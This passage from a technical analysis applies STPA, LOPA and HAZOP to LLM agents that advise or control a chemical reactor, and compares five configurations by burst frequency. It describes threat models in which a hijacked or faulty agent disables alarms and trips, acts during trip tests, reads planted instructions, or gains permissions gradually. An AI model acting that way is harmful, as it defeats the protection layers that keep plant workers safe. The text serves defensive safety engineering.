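Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to write rules for an agent's tools. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. They ask what each person affected values, what loss would violate it, and which behaviour of the agent could cause that loss. For instance, a user values privacy, and the agent might mention a medical appointment in an e-mail to colleagues. The resulting rule stops private details from reaching the e-mail tool.

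Software outside the agent enforces each rule before a tool runs. The rules come in four types, which could apply to D as follows.

| Type of rule | Example for D |
|---|---|
| Always refuse | Any write to the permitted range, an alarm limit or the trip |
| Always require | A reading from an independent temperature sensor before each increase |
| Allow without asking | A setpoint from 75 to 82°C while cooling water flows and the sensors agree |
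| Ask a person | The first setpoint after a trip |

Doshi and colleagues then searched a formal model of the calendar agent for sequences of actions that leaked private data. The search quickly found such sequences when the agent had no rules, but found none once the rules were in place. This is a stronger result than a low failure rate in tests, because a persistent attacker may need only one success. But it covers only hazards that someone wrote into the model, and only sequences up to a fixed number of steps.

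Requests for confirmation should be rare, since people who get too many stop reading them. Rules also do little when the model fails to act. Software can refuse a bad setpoint, but it can't make the model recognise a cooling failure, so the PLC should cut the feed when the cooling flow drops, without waiting for the AI system.

### A and B: harm through misinformed people

A and B cannot send a command to the reactor, so the reviewer looks for wrong answers that someone might act on.

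In A, a technician might ask how to restart the feed after a trip. If the answer leaves out the cooling water check, the technician could restart the feed into a vessel with no cooling. In B, the weekly summary might report an average temperature of 80°C without mentioning that the vessel reached 88°C for a few minutes on three nights. The alarm is set at 90°C, so it would not have sounded. The supervisor would then have no reason to inspect the cooling pump before it failed completely.

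A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) of these cases would need the number of questions asked, the share of dangerous answers and the chance that someone acts on one. The plant has none of these figures. Which layers of protection count also depends on the answer, so a single number for A or B would hide differences between answers. A wrong feed rate leaves the alarm, trip and relief device working, but a wrong opening pressure for the relief device could disable the last layer without anyone noticing.

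The HAZOP team can instead treat the model as a new cause of human errors already on its list. One assistant could give the same wrong answer to every shift, whereas people working separately would probably make different mistakes. It could also make a double check useless if both technicians ask it the same question. For any job that affects a protection layer, the second technician should therefore use the original manual. With that rule and a log of the answers, A and B could go ahead without a numerical limit.

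### The calculation for C, D and E

In the other three configurations, the model's output leads directly to a setpoint or a safeguard, so the analyst can attempt a LOPA. A harmful instruction here means one that would burst the vessel if every protection layer failed. The calculation assumes one a year. The other assumptions are:

| Protection layer | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Operator's review of the advice | 0.1 |
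| Limits in the PLC | 0.1 |
| Operator's response to the alarm | 0.1 |
| Trip | 0.01 |
| Relief device | 0.01 |

The tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year, the usual figure for an accident that kills one person. The first calculation for this reactor used 10⁻⁶ because a burst could kill several people. This calculation assumes that the plant now keeps everyone except one operator away from the vessel during a batch.

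| Configuration | Calculation | Bursts a year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, counting every layer | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | One hundredth |
| C, counting the operator once | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | One tenth |
| D | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | One tenth |
| E | 1 × 0.01 | 10⁻² | 1,000 times |
| E, with the trip out of its reach | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | Ten times |

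The lower figure for C relies on the same operator to reject bad advice and, if that fails, to respond to the alarm. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) does not allow this. Bridges and Dowell, who helped create the method, say an analyst may count a work group, such as one shift of operators, only once in a scenario, so a colleague on the same shift would earn no extra credit either. HSE (2016) adds that operators both control the process and reduce its risks, so it is hard to show that the two tasks are independent.

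When the operator is counted only once, C scores no better than D. To score better, C needs someone outside the shift to review the advice, such as a process engineer who approves the day's setpoints in advance.

The figure for D depends on how the plant built its alarm. The process-safety standard allows two places in the control system, and the harmful setpoint and the PLC's limits already use both, so the alarm counts only if it has its own sensor and panel. Otherwise D rises to 10⁻⁵, which is exactly the limit.

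E breaks the method's condition of independence, because it can both start the accident and disable the limits, the alarm and the trip. The calculation deals with this by giving those three layers no credit. That may be too harsh, since a model that sends a bad setpoint will not necessarily disable the trip as well. If q is the share of harmful instructions that come with all three layers disabled, then:

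bursts a year = q × 10⁻² + (1 − q) × 10⁻⁶

To meet the limit, q would have to be below about 1 in 1,100. Nobody has measured q, and an attacker who controlled the agent would try to raise it to 1.

Removing E's access to the trip makes the largest single improvement, reducing the frequency by a factor of 100, but the frequency is still ten times too high. Protecting the alarm limit as well would reduce it to the maximum allowed, with no margin. Protecting the PLC's limits too would make configuration E the same as D.

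### How far the figures can be wrong

The rate of one harmful instruction a year is an assumption, and no published test has measured it for a language model at a real reactor. D would still meet the limit with ten a year, but E would meet it only with fewer than one in 1,000 years.

If D makes 100 decisions a day, the limit of ten harmful instructions a year is one in 3,650 decisions. To show with 95% confidence that D stays within this limit, the plant would need to test about 11,000 realistic decisions and find no harmful instructions. If it tested only 1,000, as in the earlier example, and found none, it could not rule out up to about 110 harmful instructions a year at the same confidence level, 11 times the limit.

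Simple multiplication overstates the risk when harmful instructions are frequent, so the analyst starts from the first layer's failure rate, as in the earlier case of a trip that must act every month. Bridges and colleagues do this when demands come more than twice as often as tests. With yearly tests, a failure probability of 0.1 means that the PLC's limits fail 0.2 times a year. D would then cause about 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, however many excessive setpoints the model sent. This correction does not help with harmful setpoints inside the permitted range, because the PLC's limits accept them even when working perfectly.

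The probabilities for the other layers are also uncertain, usually by a factor of ten in either direction according to Bridges and colleagues. Many relief valves, for example, have hand-operated valves beside them that technicians close for maintenance. Several companies found these hand-operated valves closed by mistake 1 to 4% of the time, even though they were tagged to stay open. For this arrangement, the paper recommends using a failure probability of 0.1 until the site can prove a lower one. That would raise D to 10⁻⁵ and E to one burst in ten years.

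They go further and call any calculated risk below 10⁻⁴ a year "meaningless", because errors shared by a plant's staff probably outweigh everything else at that level. Their evidence comes from nuclear power, where they count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly 6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, while licensing studies put the frequency at 10⁻⁶ a year for each reactor.

By that standard, neither the results for C and D nor the 10⁻⁵ limit means much on its own. Bridges and colleagues recommend trusting comparisons between alternatives rather than the numbers. Companies also set most of their limits by applying similar calculations to plants that experts already considered safe, so some of the errors cancel out. This doesn't apply to errors in the AI system's error rate, because companies had no comparable systems when they set the limits.

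Comparisons between configurations are safer, but they assume that each produces harmful instructions at the same rate. On that assumption, E's frequency is 10,000 times D's. E's rate is probably higher, because E has more tools to misuse, reads more material that could contain planted instructions, and is a more attractive target. A higher rate would widen the gap, so the ranking of D and E is secure. The ranking of C and D could be wrong, because their frequencies differ by at most a factor of ten. If operators asked C for advice only twice a day while D made 100 decisions, C could produce far fewer harmful instructions.

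A yearly rate also treats errors as independent, but a model can repeat the same one. When Vyas and Mercangöz gave two models more information about the process in a further test on six failed scenarios, both still proposed sending more liquid out of an already draining drum in several trials. If the reactor's model misreads a certain sensor fault, it may do so every time the fault occurs, and again after the plant rejects its first proposal. Having a second model check the proposals may not help. When the researchers had a second call to the same model review each proposal, the plant stopped in 15 of 20 scenarios with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 13 without the review.

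The multiplication is also invalid because attackers can choose when to act. The trip's 0.01 probability of failure is an average over the year, but during a test that bypasses the trip, the probability is 1. If an attacker waited for the test, only the PLC's limits, the alarm and the relief device would protect the vessel, and one harmful instruction to D would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting it instead of one in a million. The plant can reduce this risk by withdrawing D's write access whenever a protection layer is out of service.

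The reactor is dangerous for only part of the year, but this does not justify reducing E's figure. If the plant ran 200 batches a year with two critical hours in each, the vessel would be at risk for about 4.6% of the time, and multiplying by this share would cut E from 10⁻² to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. Bridges and colleagues warn against this calculation for cooling failures, because equipment can fail before the critical hours and stay broken. Similarly, if E changes a trip setting on a Sunday, the setting will still be wrong when Monday's batch begins.

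### Assuming that the model will do its worst

If nobody knows the model's failure rate, engineers can assume that it will take the worst action its permissions allow, at the worst time, and work out the consequences. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists other safety engineering strategies that need no failure rate, including building a system stronger than necessary, dividing it into compartments and fitting a quick shutdown.

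| Configuration | Worst permitted action | What still protects the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives a technician the wrong opening pressure for the relief device | A second person who checks the original specification |
| B | Omits signs that the cooling is weakening | The alarm, trip and relief device |
| C | Recommends 98°C | The operator's review or alarm response, the PLC's limits, the trip and the relief device |
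| D | Chooses 82°C while the control sensor reads 10 degrees low | The alarm, trip and relief device |
| E | Disables the alarm and trip, then raises the setpoint above 100°C | The relief device |

In D's worst case, the vessel would settle at 92°C. The separate alarm would sound, but if the cooling then failed, the vessel would reach the trip temperature in about 5 minutes instead of 11. D is acceptable only if the trip works without the operator's help. The table also shows that A, which has no network connection, can affect the one layer that E cannot command.

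Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. Their proof shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and input, whether the agent will break its rules. That is a good reason not to rely on predicting the model's behaviour, but a plant can still measure one system's errors or limit their effects, for example by restricting the system to a narrow range of setpoints, as in D.

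Assuming the worst still requires judgement about how many layers are enough. If the plant required two layers that the model could not influence, E with a protected trip would pass, although it fails the LOPA. The approach also ignores the benefits of using an agent. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios in the simulated plant ended in a shutdown. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B and some form of checking, the count fell to between 5 and 8 in the event-driven runs. Fewer shutdowns usually mean that the protection has to work less often.

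On the example reactor, D's benefit would have to be large to offset the risk it adds. Failures of the feed control loop cause 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, and D's harmful instructions cause the same number. Even if D prevented every accident that starts in that loop, the total risk would stay the same unless D also helped with other faults or gave fewer than one harmful instruction a year.

The plant could reasonably use both methods. Assuming the worst is enough to rule out write access to alarm limits and trip settings, because that access has little benefit and could lead to a burst vessel. The LOPA is more useful for comparing versions of C and D, as long as the reviewer writes down the assumed rate and tests whether a rate ten times higher would change the decision.

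### What reopens the review

An approval applies to the configuration the reviewer assessed, and later changes can turn that configuration into a different one. The table shows how configuration D could become configuration E in ten months if the plant approved each request separately.

| Month | New permission | Reason given | Layers that still count | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None; approved as D | | PLC limits, alarm, trip, relief | 10⁻⁶ |
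| March | Raise the alarm limit | Fewer nuisance alarms | PLC limits, trip, relief | 10⁻⁵ |
| June | Widen the setpoint range | A new recipe | Trip, relief | 10⁻⁴ |
| October | Bypass the trip | The yearly test | Relief | 10⁻² |

A reviewer who compared each configuration only with the previous one might accept the March and June changes as modest. The plant should compare every request with the configuration it approved in January. Temporary permissions also need an expiry date, so that the October permission ends with the test.

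Software can help detect such changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their completed forms, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. Their program found all 33 and classified each correctly. But it only compares forms, so it would miss a permission that an administrator granted without updating the form. The plant could also compare the form with the actual account settings every night.

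A new tool or account means revising the inventory and the STPA table, and a new connection means redrawing the reach graph. A new model version means repeating the tests of the complete system, so the plant has to know which version it is running. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that assist with safety analysis, and the hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and documents attributed to the wrong model version. Recording the model version with every setpoint would let investigators connect a bad setpoint to an update.

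Changes to the software around the model can also affect the hazard. In the simulated plant, GPT-5 nano with a second call as reviewer had 11 shutdowns under one set of procedures and 6 under another. The procedures differed in when the agent acted, how it diagnosed faults and what feedback it received. Each scenario ran only once per arrangement, so chance may explain part of the difference, but operators should not assume that a new prompt or trigger is harmless just because the model is unchanged.

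Changes to the plant can invalidate the review even if the AI system is unchanged. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* treats collecting drawings, interlock lists and operating limits for a model as a one-time task for each plant, which underestimates the upkeep. If engineers fit a smaller cooling pump or introduce a faster reaction, 82°C may no longer be a safe upper limit, and the trip may have to act sooner. The plant's usual change-management procedure should therefore include a check of whether an AI system uses or controls the altered equipment.

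Some changes happen too quickly for a review. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent's permissions usually stay fixed while its reliability varies with what it has just read. They propose comparing a measure of trust in the agent with the risk of each action, and refusing the action or asking a person when trust doesn't exceed risk by enough. They do not provide a tested way to measure trust at a reactor, but the plant can use simpler triggers. For example, it could switch automatically from configuration D to C when two temperature sensors disagree or the operator reports a fault. A person would have to confirm that the cause was gone before the agent's write access was restored.
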